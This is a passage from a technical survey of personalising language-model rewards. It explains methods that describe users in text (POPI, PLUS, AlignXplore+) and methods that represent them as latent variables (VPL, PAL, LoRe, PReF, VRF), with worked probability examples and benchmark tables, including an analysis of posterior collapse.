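POPI's tests used constructed users, and its describer and generator both started from Llama 3.2 3B. In the ELIX dataset, users want explanations at one of five levels, from child to expert. In Review, they differ in the sentiment and length they prefer. With the generator fixed, POPI's descriptions moved the response probabilities in the right direction in 71.5% of ELIX cases and 91.8% of Review cases, but in only 50.2% of AlignX cases where the describer had only comparisons to work from. AlignXplore's trouble with this kind of reward may therefore have more to do with AlignX than with the reward.

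Training also made the descriptions much shorter, although the loss does not penalize length. Four raw comparisons from ELIX take up 3,175 tokens (words or parts of words), a description written before training 536, and a POPI description 53. Chen and colleagues suggest that text with no predictive value brings no benefit in training, and that a separate penalty for departing from the original model's style makes the describer less likely to add it.

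Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers gave GPT-4o each user's true persona and had it compare personalised answers with the generator's ordinary ones. GPT-4o chose the personalised answer 63.8% of the time with POPI's descriptions and 47.4% of the time with an untrained describer's. When the researchers told the untrained describer to be brief, its descriptions shrank to 79 tokens, but GPT-4o still chose the personalised answer only 47.5% of the time.

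### Training the reader as well

In PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), the model that reads the description learns alongside the one that writes it. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pair a summariser with a reward model that scores responses in the light of a summary. Training repeats three steps:

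1. The summariser reads a few of a user's past comparisons and writes a summary.
2. The reward model uses the summary to score two responses to another prompt. The summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability that these scores give to the user's choice. It is −0.13 for a probability of 88%, −0.69 for 50% and −2.12 for 12%.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the summariser. The reward model then trains on the same summaries to make the recorded choices more probable.

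In the simplest test, half the constructed users preferred to read about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summariser wrote that one user "prefers short, factual information" and tends to reject detailed anecdotes. That may well have fitted the examples, but it left out which animal the user preferred. A trained summariser wrote that the user was interested in cats and wanted nothing about dogs.

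Training can resolve the same ambiguity in the running example. If most training users who picked short technical answers wanted plain wording, the summariser would learn to write "plain wording" when given such choices. In effect, training replaces a language model's general expectations about people with expectations drawn from the training users, which help only if new users resemble those users.

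Nam and colleagues then froze one model or the other to see whether both needed training. The table shows preference accuracy with 3-billion-parameter reward models and artificial users constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers. Users in the first results column value either helpfulness or honesty, while those in the second value some subset of four qualities. Each figure comes from a single run.

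| What the reward model reads | Reward model | Two kinds of user | Four qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | Trained | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Summary by an untrained 3B model | Trained | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Summary by GPT-4o | Trained | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| Summary by a trained 3B model | Fixed | 42.2% | 53.5% |
| Summary by a trained 3B model | Trained | 69.9% | 62.5% |
| The user's true preference | Trained | 69.0% | 73.1% |

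With two kinds of user, joint training did about as well as using the true preference, while GPT-4o's summaries barely improved on the pooled reward model. With four qualities, joint training beat GPT-4o's summaries by less than two points and was still more than ten points worse than using the true preference.

Training the describer and generator together may also produce descriptions that work poorly with other generators. Chen and colleagues alternated between training POPI's describer and its generator, using models with 1 billion weights. The descriptions grew from 223 tokens to 2,048. The win rate was 54.6% with the generator trained alongside the describer, close to the 58.1% from two-stage training. With the original generator, it was only 17.0%, compared with 52.5% for two-stage training.

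PLUS may be less prone to this because its prompts ask for summaries of under 50 or 100 words. But the summariser's reward changes whenever the reward model does, and Nam and colleagues warn that training can be unstable. As one remedy, they suggest freezing the summariser after one pass through the data and continuing to train only the reward model.

### Descriptions that can be updated

Rereading a user's whole history after each new choice takes a lot of computation. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, January 2026) presents AlignXplore+, a model that can revise an existing description using only the new choices. It has 8 billion weights and was trained on AlignX, news clicks and data on Amazon books.

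Its imitation stage uses about 540,000 examples written by Qwen3-32B. This model reads the early part of a user's history and several later pairs without the user's choices. For each later pair, it describes the preferences that seem relevant. The method discards descriptions that lead to a wrong prediction and, if at least three remain, merges them into one. The merged description must correctly predict at least 80% of the later choices tested. As in SynthesizeMe, a wrong reason can pass the filter, but a description that must predict several later choices is less likely to focus too narrowly on one aspect of the user.

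For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues selected about 112,000 instances that they consider to require reasoning. They had a small model predict each choice before and after fine-tuning on such predictions. If the fine-tuned model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.98 and the original gave it 0.50, the instance scores log(0.98/0.50) = 0.67. If the original already gave it 0.95, the score is only 0.03, and the instance is probably too easy for a model to learn much from. They kept high-scoring instances within a chosen range of difficulty.

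This score measures how much fine-tuning helps, which is not quite the same as a need for reasoning, because fine-tuning can teach a model any regularity in the data. In a trial with a tenth of the data, models trained on examples chosen by the two selection procedures reached 67.8% on AlignX, compared with 65.4% for models trained on random examples.

The reward also takes later updates into account. The model writes four descriptions from the early history, picks one at random and writes four updates of it from the later history. Each description earns r, the probability that a downstream model gives to the user's next choice when it reads that description. An early description also gets a bonus:

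total reward = r + γ × (average r of the four updates)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the bonus. As published, the formula gives the same bonus to all four early descriptions, although the updates build on only one. A shared bonus would cancel out when training compares each reward with the group average, so the bonus can favour descriptions that update well only if it goes to the one the model updated. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy on AlignX by 1.4 points when the model read the whole history at once, and by 2.6 points when it updated its description halfway through.

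### Passing a description to another model

Chen and colleagues tested how well POPI's descriptions transfer to other models by giving them to eight models not used in training, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's personalised answers to that model's ordinary ones, averaged over the eight. Roleplay is a dataset of conversations with constructed users with detailed personas.

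| Dataset | Tokens, raw comparisons | Tokens, POPI | Win rate, raw comparisons | Win rate, untrained description | Win rate, POPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX | 3,175 | 53 | 63.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% |
| Review | 3,049 | 321 | 62.9% | 54.3% | 79.9% |
| Roleplay | 3,021 | 200 | 43.0% | 47.6% | 52.6% |

On ELIX, descriptions by POPI's 3B model also beat those by an untrained Llama model with 90 billion weights, which reached 64.0%. Roleplay results varied widely around their average. Claude 4 Sonnet's answers got worse when personalised with POPI's descriptions, with a win rate of 37.6%. Eight comparisons on scattered topics revealed little about these users, so the descriptions mostly listed general interests.

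Liu and colleagues tested whether a description written by one model can help another model predict preferences. The next table gives preference accuracy on AlignX for each combination of the model that wrote the description and the model that used it.

| Writer | Read by Qwen3-8B | Read by Qwen2.5-7B | Read by GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 62.7% | 60.5% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
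| AlignXplore | 66.6% | 65.2% | 64.7% |
| AlignXplore+ | 75.0% | 73.9% | 69.9% |

AlignXplore+ scores highest whichever model reads the descriptions, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, falls from nine points to about one when the reader is GPT-OSS-20B.

AlignXplore's own tests show more clearly how much the scores depend on the judge. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge in its main experiments, its descriptions scored 65.3%, slightly above the 64.6% for the users' true preferences. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the true preferences scored 79.0% and AlignXplore's descriptions 67.6%. The weaker judge could not make full use of an accurate description, so a reward based on such a judge cannot fully reflect accuracy.

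Nam and colleagues found that PLUS's summaries also helped GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 predict real people's choices in PRISM conversations. On controversial topics, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 73.0%, but GPT-4.1's rose only from 69.1% to 72.3%, and GPT-4.1 did not improve on users new to the summariser. GPT-4o started 17 points behind GPT-4.1, so much of its gain may come from correcting its poor default judgement. Many of the summaries printed in the paper describe a preference for detailed or balanced answers, which could help predict almost any user's choices. Giving the models a different user's summary, as Ryan and colleagues did with personas, would show how much of the gain depends on information specific to each user.

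### Text or numbers

A short description loses detail. In ELIX, POPI's descriptions of a college student and an expert both list technical accuracy, jargon and additional examples as preferences, so they barely distinguish the two users. A capable model may do better with the original comparisons. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 had a win rate of 79.4% with the original comparisons and 70.9% with POPI's descriptions, although 200 prompts are too few to be sure of the difference. The smallest Llama model did better with the descriptions, winning 62.7% of the time, compared with 27.2% with the original comparisons.

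Writing a good description also takes time, because AlignXplore and AlignXplore+ generate a chain of reasoning first. The reasoning seems worth the time. On AlignX, the judge chose the right answer 65.0% of the time using descriptions that Qwen3-32B wrote with extended reasoning, and 57.6% using those it wrote without it. A system can save time by describing each user once and reusing the text. When Chen and colleagues wrote a fresh description for every prompt, POPI's win rate on ELIX rose only from 63.8% to 66.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

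*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) describes BLUE, a method that combines written user profiles with numerical ones. In two examples that follow a user's profile through training, generic language and unsupported speculation gradually disappear.

People can find mistakes in a readable description, and some mistakes remain after training. Liu and colleagues examined descriptions of one user who followed American politics. Untrained Qwen3-8B wrote that this user valued experienced leadership over charisma, although the user had chosen a text calling for a charismatic candidate. AlignXplore cited a passage as evidence of the user's taste when the user had rejected it. They judged AlignXplore+'s description to be better supported, but this is a single case, and they developed the model themselves.

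Nam and colleagues propose letting users read their summaries and edit or delete what is wrong, much as Wojtowicz and colleagues did with inferred reasons. However, a system that sends a readable description to another company's model discloses the user's preferences in plain words. Chen and colleagues note that nothing in POPI's objective keeps personal details such as age or gender out of the text.

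## Representing the user as a hidden variable

A description such as "prefers short answers" commits a system to one interpretation of a user's choices. With a latent variable, the system can assign probabilities to several interpretations. The simplest latent variable has two values, such as "prefers short" and "prefers long". For example, the two types of user might be equally common, and users might make the choice typical of their type 80% of the time.

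If a user has chosen the short answer three times out of three, the probability that they are of the "prefers short" type is

0.5 × 0.8³ / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 98.5%

To predict the next choice, the model averages over both types, which gives a probability of 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2 ≈ 79.1% that the user will choose the short answer again. If the user had chosen it only two times out of three, the "prefers short" type would have a probability of 0.128 / 0.160 = 80%, and the probability of a short answer next would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

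Each short choice multiplies the odds of "prefers short" by four, and each long choice divides them by four. Two short choices and one long one therefore give the same odds as a single short choice. The predicted probability that the user's next choice will be short never exceeds 80%, however many choices it is based on, because users depart from their type a fifth of the time.

The result also depends on which types the model includes. Suppose we add a third type, users with no preference about length, and each type makes up a third of users. After three short choices, the probability of "prefers short" is only 79%, and the next choice is short with probability 73%. Neither version has a value for "prefers plain wording", so neither can represent a user who picked the short answers for that reason.

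### Variational Preference Learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes VPL, which represents a user by a list of numbers, z. Training determines what the numbers mean, so nobody has to list the types of user in advance. The list had 512 entries in the tests with GPT-2 and 1,024 in those with Llama 2 7B.

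This approach trains an *encoder* and a reward model together. The encoder reads some of a user's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over z, with a mean and a spread for each number in z. The reward model assigns the score r(x, y, z) to a response y to a prompt x. As in a pooled reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into choice probabilities.

Ideally, training would make the recorded choices as probable as possible after averaging over every value of z:

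P(choices) = ∫ P(choices | z) p(z) dz

Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution that the model assumes before it sees any of the user's choices. With two types, the integral is a sum of two terms, 0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.26. With 512 numbers and a neural network for r, it has no exact formula, and trying just ten values of each number would take 10⁵¹² evaluations. VPL instead maximises a quantity that it can estimate by sampling:

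objective = average of log P(choices | z), with z drawn from q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The distribution q is the encoder's output for this user. The first term, the expected log-likelihood, is high when q concentrates on values of z that make the choices probable. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior and is zero when the two are the same. It penalises strong conclusions about a user, so they improve the objective only when the gain in the first term exceeds the penalty. The constant β sets the weight of this penalty.

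With β = 1, the objective can never exceed the logarithm of the exact likelihood, and it equals it only when q is the exact posterior. The two-type example is small enough to check this. The table shows three possible outputs for a user who made three short choices:

| Probability q gives to "prefers short" | Expected log-likelihood | KL divergence | Objective with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.749 | 0 | −2.75 |
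| 98.5% | −0.733 | 0.614 | −1.35 |
| 100% | −0.669 | 0.693 | −1.36 |

The correct posterior, 98.5%, gives the best value, log 0.26. Complete certainty does slightly worse, and ignoring the evidence does far worse.

In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for one dataset and to 0 for the other, UltraFeedback-P. With β = 0, the objective is just the expected log-likelihood, which in the table is highest at complete certainty. The encoder can then make the spread of z as narrow as possible without penalty, so the spread no longer reliably measures how much remains unknown about a user. The opposite failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder produces the same output for every user and the reward model ignores it. Kim and Kim (2026) found that it affects VPL in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

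### Making VPL work on text

Each training step predicts one comparison from others by the same user:

1. The encoder reads the context examples and outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in z.
2. The method draws z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. Written this way, z changes smoothly with μ and σ, so training can adjust both despite the randomness.
3. The reward model uses z to score the two responses in the comparison to be predicted.
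4. Training adjusts both networks to increase the objective.

Eight context examples contain 16 responses, which is a lot of text to process at every step. The method therefore runs each response and its prompt through a pre-trained language model once and stores the resulting *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. These embeddings stay frozen during training. A small network turns the two embeddings in each comparison into a single vector, and an attention layer combines the vectors from all the comparisons. This design lets the encoder accept different numbers of comparisons, and the encoder can learn to give little weight to those that contain no information about the user.

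On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found it essential to show the model each comparison several times (four or eight) with different context examples. If a comparison always came with the same context, the networks could memorise the combination. Varying the context makes the encoder more likely to learn what a user's choices have in common. In the UltraFeedback-P tests, the context examples came from a fixed pool of 100 comparisons for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, so a new user would have to answer a few questions from this pool. Poddar and colleagues call this a limitation and would like to infer preferences from ordinary conversation instead.

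Using the reward model to train a system that serves many users raises another problem. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on very different scales, so users with large rewards can have too much influence on training. They replace each score with the average probability that the response beats each of a sample of alternatives, given z. Suppose an answer leads three others by 2, 0 and −1 points. Its new reward is (0.88 + 0.50 + 0.27) / 3 = 0.55. If another user's scores are ten times as large, the leads are 20, 0 and −10 points, but the new reward is only 0.50.

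This average is the Borda count from the first section, calculated for one user instead of the whole population. It puts every user's rewards between 0 and 1 without changing which of two answers a given user is predicted to prefer, so it doesn't affect preference accuracy. Poddar and colleagues used it in simulated robot tasks, where the rescaled rewards led to better results.

### Prototypes

In VPL, z can be any list of numbers. Other methods restrict z so that they have less to learn about each new user. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) starts from the ideal point model from psychology. In this model, each response is a point in a space, each user has an ideal point, and users tend to choose the response closer to their ideal point. PAL makes each user's ideal point a weighted average of a few shared *prototypes*. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

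Suppose the space has one dimension, length, with prototypes at 40 and 160 words. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 160 = 70 words. This user prefers a 40-word answer, which is 30 words off, to a 120-word answer, which is 50 words off. A user with equal weights has an ideal length of 100 words, so they prefer 120 words to both 40 and 200. A score that only rises or only falls with length could not represent this second user. The model also cannot represent a user whose ideal length is 20 words, because a weighted average always lies between the prototypes.

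PAL learns the prototypes and the space from the training users' comparisons. For a new user, it keeps both fixed and fits only the weights. In a second version of PAL, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the same user can have one ideal for questions about databases and another for requests for comfort. This version compares directions in the space rather than distances. Ryan and colleagues did the same when they implemented PAL for their benchmark.

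More prototypes can represent more kinds of user, but each one adds a weight to estimate. In tests with constructed users, Chen and colleagues found that new users had to supply more comparisons as the number of prototypes grew. When training users supplied too few comparisons, a model with several prototypes could predict less accurately than a model with one.

### Weights on shared reward functions

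LoRe and PReF, both from 2025, learn a small set of reward functions that all users share. They give each user a weight for each function and add up the results:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

Each φ is a shared function that scores a response, and the weights w₁ to w_K describe the user. Suppose there are two functions, one for brevity and one for plain wording. The table scores the two answers to the encryption question for two users:

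| | Brevity | Plainness | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (40 words, technical terms) | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Answer B (120 words, padlock) | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Answer A scores 0.8 points higher than the other answer for the first user, who chooses it with probability 69%. It scores 1.2 points lower for the second user, who chooses it with probability 23%.

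*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the functions and the training users' weights together. As in PAL, the weights are never negative and add up to 1. In the main experiments, each function is only a linear formula applied to a frozen embedding of 4,096 numbers. Bose and colleagues also show that PAL's second version is a special case of the weighted sum.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows weights of any size, including negative ones. Its method, PReF, arranges the training data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then models the whole table with a few numbers per user and a few per pair. Training is unstable if it starts from random numbers, so PReF first applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main patterns in a table, and then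 refines the result. PReF needs many users' choices on the same pairs, which most public datasets lack. For PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate additional users, so that each prompt had 50 preferences. With 40 choices per new user, using more than about six functions improved results only a little.

The functions do not come with names such as "brevity", so Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label them from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the preferences the researchers had given their constructed users. But a single weight has no fixed meaning, because the functions and weights can change together and still produce the same rewards.

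### How certain are the weights?

For a new user, LoRe and PReF keep the functions fixed and search for the weights that best fit the user's choices. With few examples, these weights can be misleading. Suppose that in each of the three context examples, the short answer scored two points higher on brevity and one point higher on plainness. Its total lead is then 2w₁ + w₂, which is largest when w₁ = 1, since the weights add up to 1. LoRe would therefore put all the weight on brevity and predict with 88% confidence that the user will prefer answer A for the encryption question.

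The evidence for this is weak. Putting all the weight on brevity gives the three choices a probability of 68%, but putting it all on plainness gives them 39%. If all combinations of weights are equally likely beforehand, and the model averages over them according to how well each explains the choices, the probability of answer A is only 54%. PReF falls in between. It penalizes large weights, which in this example leads it to give brevity twice the weight of plainness. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, PReF gives answer A a probability of 68%.

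Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, try to take this uncertainty into account. Their method, VRF, combines an encoder like VPL's with the weighted sum:

1. The encoder turns each comparison into a Gaussian estimate of where the user lies in a space of preferences.
2. VRF merges these estimates, giving more weight to those with a smaller variance (the square of the spread). If one comparison suggests the value 2 with variance 1, and another suggests 5 with variance 4, the merged estimate is (2/1 + 5/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 2.6, with variance 0.8.
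3. Each shared reward function has a Gaussian of its own in the same space. VRF measures how far the user's Gaussian is from each of these, taking both position and spread into account, and gives closer functions larger weights.

The merged variance depends only on the variances of the separate estimates. If both comparisons had suggested the value 2, the merged variance would still be 0.8. Contradictory choices therefore do not make VRF's estimate of a user less certain unless the encoder assigns high variance to the individual comparisons.

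VRF also makes predictions more cautious when the shared functions disagree about a pair. It calculates the average lead m across the functions, using the user's weights, and the variance v of the leads around that average. The probability of the choice is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

For the user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, answer A leads by two points on brevity and trails by two on plainness. This gives m = 0.8 and v = 3.36, and the correction lowers the probability of answer A from 69% to 63%. The correction never changes which answer VRF predicts, but it makes ambiguous pairs count for less in training. It can also be unwarranted, because VRF would treat the disagreement between the two functions as uncertainty even if the user were known to weigh brevity and plainness at exactly 70 to 30. Lee and colleagues nevertheless report higher accuracy than VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF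 on all three of their datasets.

The methods differ in what they store about a user and in how they place a new one:

| Method | What represents the user | How it places a new user |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | A Gaussian over a list of numbers | Runs the encoder once |
| PAL | A point among shared prototypes | Fits the weights on the prototypes |
| LoRe | Weights on shared functions, adding up to 1 | Fits the weights |
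| PReF | Weights on shared functions, positive or negative | Fits the weights, with a penalty on large ones |
| VRF | A Gaussian, which determines weights on shared functions | Runs the encoder once |

An encoder is fast. Lee and colleagues measured 0.2 milliseconds per user for VPL and 0.6 for VRF, not counting the time to read the comparisons, while the methods that fit weights took 83 to 114 milliseconds. Even a tenth of a second would rarely matter for one user, but it adds up over millions of users.

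Fitting weights, as PReF does, may make better use of a longer record than an encoder like VPL's. Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model compare answers chosen for a new constructed user with a model's ordinary answers. After 5 choices, the personalised answers won 77% of the time with PReF and 78% with VPL. After 20 choices, they won 85% of the time with PReF and 80% with VPL. An encoder has to learn from its training data how to combine 20 choices, whereas a fitting procedure finds the weights that best explain all of them.

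### Choosing the questions

A system that can ask a new user to compare answers should choose the pairs that reveal the most about the user. In the two-type example, the information a question gives about the user's type is the uncertainty about the user's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the type were known. Before the user has made any choices, a question about length gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. After three choices of the shorter answer, it gives only 0.74 − 0.72 = 0.02 bits, because the type is already almost certain. A question that both types answer in the same way never gives any information.

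VPL applies this idea to whole sets of questions. For each set, it runs the encoder on every possible combination of answers (256 for eight questions), then picks the set expected to narrow down z the most. To simplify the calculation, it treats all combinations as equally likely. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues needed half as many questions to reach the same performance as with randomly chosen ones. They did not test this on language models, where training with β at or near 0 would make the spread of z a poor guide to which questions to ask.

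VPL chooses its questions once, after training, and asks every new user the same ones, while PReF chooses each question based on the user's previous answers. It looks for the pair of responses for which the plausible weights give the most conflicting predictions. In the three context examples, the short answer always led by two points on brevity and one on plainness. These choices help estimate 2w₁ + w₂ but don't show how the user would trade one quality against the other. PReF would therefore have a language model write a short answer full of jargon and a longer one in plain words, much like the two answers to the encryption question. In tests with constructed users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

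*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) also picks one question at a time. One version calculates how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the user's type, as in the two-type example, and another calculates how much it would reduce uncertainty about the user's other preferences. The second version can be more useful because an answer may reveal a lot about a part of z that hardly affects the predictions the system has to make.

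*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure to decide when to stop asking questions. It builds on VPL but infers z from answers to survey questions, and it stops when the value of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the best question's value at the start. In the two-type example, a fourth question about length is worth about 7% as much as the first, so a 10% threshold would end the questioning. On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement from using all the answers, while a standard adaptive testing method kept at most 42%.

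### Learning from other users or from text

All of these methods learn from other users which preferences exist and how common they are. If the training users differed only in the length they liked, no value of z would mean "prefers plain wording", and the model could not infer that preference however many more choices it observed. A prompted language model was trained on text about many kinds of taste, so it can describe a preference that none of those users had.

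The training data may also contain less disagreement than the population does. Chen and colleagues point out that companies and researchers often give annotators strict criteria or keep only those who agree with the expected answers. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, users agreed on 94% of the 12,487 training pairs judged by more than one user. A latent-variable model can learn little about how users differ from such data, even if the same people might disagree more when judging by their own taste.

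Training on artificial users can still help personalise answers for real ones. Shenfeld and colleagues learned PReF's shared functions entirely from artificial users, whose preferences covered seven attributes such as length. They then recruited 28 volunteers, fitted each person's weights to 15 of their choices and used those weights to personalise GPT-4o's answers. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to the ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The seven familiar attributes apparently covered enough of what these volunteers cared about to make personalisation useful, though a person with more unusual tastes would gain less.

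Learning from users also has an advantage over relying on general knowledge. A latent-variable model, like the trained summariser in PLUS, can learn from a population's choices whether people who pick short answers mostly want brevity or plain wording. To train it, someone must first collect comparisons from many people and record who made each one. The reward model also sees the prompt, so it can learn that some users want short answers to technical questions and longer ones when they are grieving, but only if the training data contain both kinds of conversation.

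VISTA directly compares the two sources of knowledge. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B people's survey answers, either written out in the prompt or turned into a latent variable that adjusts the model's internal calculations, and had it predict each person's other answers. On the World Values Survey, the latent variable did better by 2.6 percentage points. The encoder, which produces the latent variable, had been trained on answers to the same survey from 3,956 people, none of whom were in the test. Xu and colleagues then kept this encoder for a different survey, PrimeX, and retrained only the part that adjusts Llama. The lead shrank to 0.4 points, effectively a tie. This fits the idea that what a model learns from one group's answers carries over only partly to new questions, although every method also had less to gain from knowing the individual on PrimeX.

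## Tests with constructed users: does the hidden variable describe the user?

A latent-variable model can predict many choices correctly even if its latent variable, the set of numbers meant to describe the user, has no effect on its scores. Constructed users make this failure easier to detect because the researchers know which rule each user follows and can check whether the latent variable reflects it.

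### The original experiments

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on text, using GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. Their simplest dataset, Pets, has a single prompt, which asks the model to talk about one kind of pet. The responses are sentences written by GPT-4, 100 for each of four animals. The two types of user both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. Before each prediction, VPL received one to four of the user's choices between a sentence about dogs and a sentence about cats.

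The two types of user disagree about only one of the six pairings of animals, dogs and cats, so a pooled reward model based on GPT-2 scored 94.92% on the full dataset. On pairs of dogs and cats alone, it scored 63.27%, which is above 50% because the data were unbalanced. VPL scored 100% on both.

A harder test used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses on several qualities. Each constructed user cares about one quality and always picks the response rated higher on it. In the two-type version, that quality is either helpfulness or honesty. The four-type version adds truthfulness and how well a response follows instructions.

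For the two-type version, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the types agreed or had no preference, which left about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs. For the four-type version, they removed pairs on which all four types agreed, along with each type's ties, which left about 7,500 pairs per type. Some types can still agree on a pair in this version, as *CoPL* (2025) points out.

With two types, the filter means that users of different types always make opposite choices, so a pooled model scores about 50% however well it judges the text. A single context example is also enough, in principle, to reveal a user's type. The table shows preference accuracy:

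| Reward model | Two types, GPT-2 | Two types, Llama 2 7B | Four types, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 49.84% | 47.17% | 53.48% |
| VPL | 74.75% | 76.41% | 61.49% |

The GPT-2 figures are averages of three runs, and the Llama figures come from one. VPL's 25-point lead with GPT-2 applies only to the disputed pairs, which make up about 6% of the original data. If VPL matched the pooled model on the rest, its lead over the whole dataset would be about 1.5 points.

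Drawing the context examples from a small fixed pool makes the task easier, because the encoder can memorise how each type of user answers each question without having to recognise honesty or helpfulness in unseen text.

Much of VPL's remaining error probably came from judging the responses rather than from inferring the user's type. Poddar and colleagues also ran a test with only the honesty type from the four-type data, which left nothing to infer about the user. VPL scored 77.16% and the pooled model scored 77.04%. VPL's two-type scores are close to this, although the data differ. Its four-type score is about 16 points lower, so it may often have inferred the wrong type in that test.

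Poddar and colleagues also reversed some of the users' context answers at test time. VPL still beat the pooled model when they reversed a quarter of the answers, and longer contexts made it more accurate. More answers help because the correct ones usually outnumber the reversed ones. If every correct answer reveals the user's type but a quarter of the answers are wrong, a single answer indicates the right type 75% of the time, while a majority vote over eight answers does so 93% of the time.

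With half the answers reversed, VPL did no better than the pooled model. The reversal leaves the text of the context examples unchanged, so VPL's advantage in the original experiments must have come from the users' choices. This is good evidence that the latent variable described the user in those experiments.

### A repeat with newer models

In March 2026, Kim and Kim published a repeat of these tests with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested their own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). The table gives average accuracy over three runs:

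| Model | Method | Pets | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pooled | 57.48% | 62.25% | 57.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | VPL | 99.67% | 62.37% | 57.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SPL | 100.0% | 63.28% | 61.56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pooled | 60.74% | 62.59% | 57.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VPL | 75.33% | 62.66% | 57.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SPL | 100.0% | 63.71% | 62.21% |

With the smaller model, VPL still handled Pets almost perfectly but did no better than the pooled model on either UltraFeedback dataset. Kim and Kim tried three values of β, the weight of the KL penalty in VPL's objective, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, but VPL's accuracy on four types stayed between 56.9% and 57.3%. They attribute this to posterior collapse, which was already known from other latent-variable models.

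### How the latent variable collapses

Collapse can follow in four steps from the two parts of VPL's objective, the fit to the user's choices and the KL penalty:

1. Early in training, the encoder's output contains little reliable information about the user. Preferences are noisy, and the encoder has to compress several long texts into one list of numbers.
2. The reward model also receives the prompt and the response, which are enough to predict the choices that most users share. At this stage z mostly adds noise to the scores, so the reward model learns to give it little weight.
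3. Once the scores no longer depend on z, no change to the encoder can make the choices more probable. The only term it can still improve is the KL penalty.
4. That penalty is zero when the encoder's output equals the prior. The encoder therefore moves towards the same output for every user, and z becomes pure noise, which the reward model has every reason to keep ignoring.

Kim and Kim saw this during training. The encoder's means and log-variances carried some signal at first, then drifted towards zero, their value under the prior.

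The earlier example with "prefers short" and "prefers long" users shows why training can get stuck. Suppose again that a user has made three short choices. The reward model can use the type, giving the typical choice a probability of 80%, or ignore it and give every choice 50%. The table shows the objective with β = 1:

| Probability the encoder gives to "prefers short" | Reward model ignores the type | Reward model uses the type |
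|---|---|---|
| 50%, the same as the prior | −2.08 | −2.75 |
| 98.5%, the correct posterior | −2.69 | −1.35 |

The objective reaches its best value, −1.35, only when both networks use the information about the user. If neither does, changing only the encoder lowers the objective from −2.08 to −2.69, and changing only the reward model lowers it to −2.75. Training adjusts both at once, but in small steps, and a small step barely raises the objective when both networks make almost no use of the information.

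The penalty in Kim and Kim's experiments was far weaker than in this example. At their lowest setting, even a KL divergence of 1,000 would reduce the objective by only 0.0003. Such a weak penalty can remove information about the user only if that information hardly improves the predictions. So the main problem was probably that the encoder found no useful signal, not that the penalty was too strong.

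### Three checks for collapse

As a first check, Kim and Kim count *active units*, the numbers in z whose mean has a variance above 0.005 across the evaluation data. On four types, none of VPL's 1,024 numbers was active at any of the three settings.

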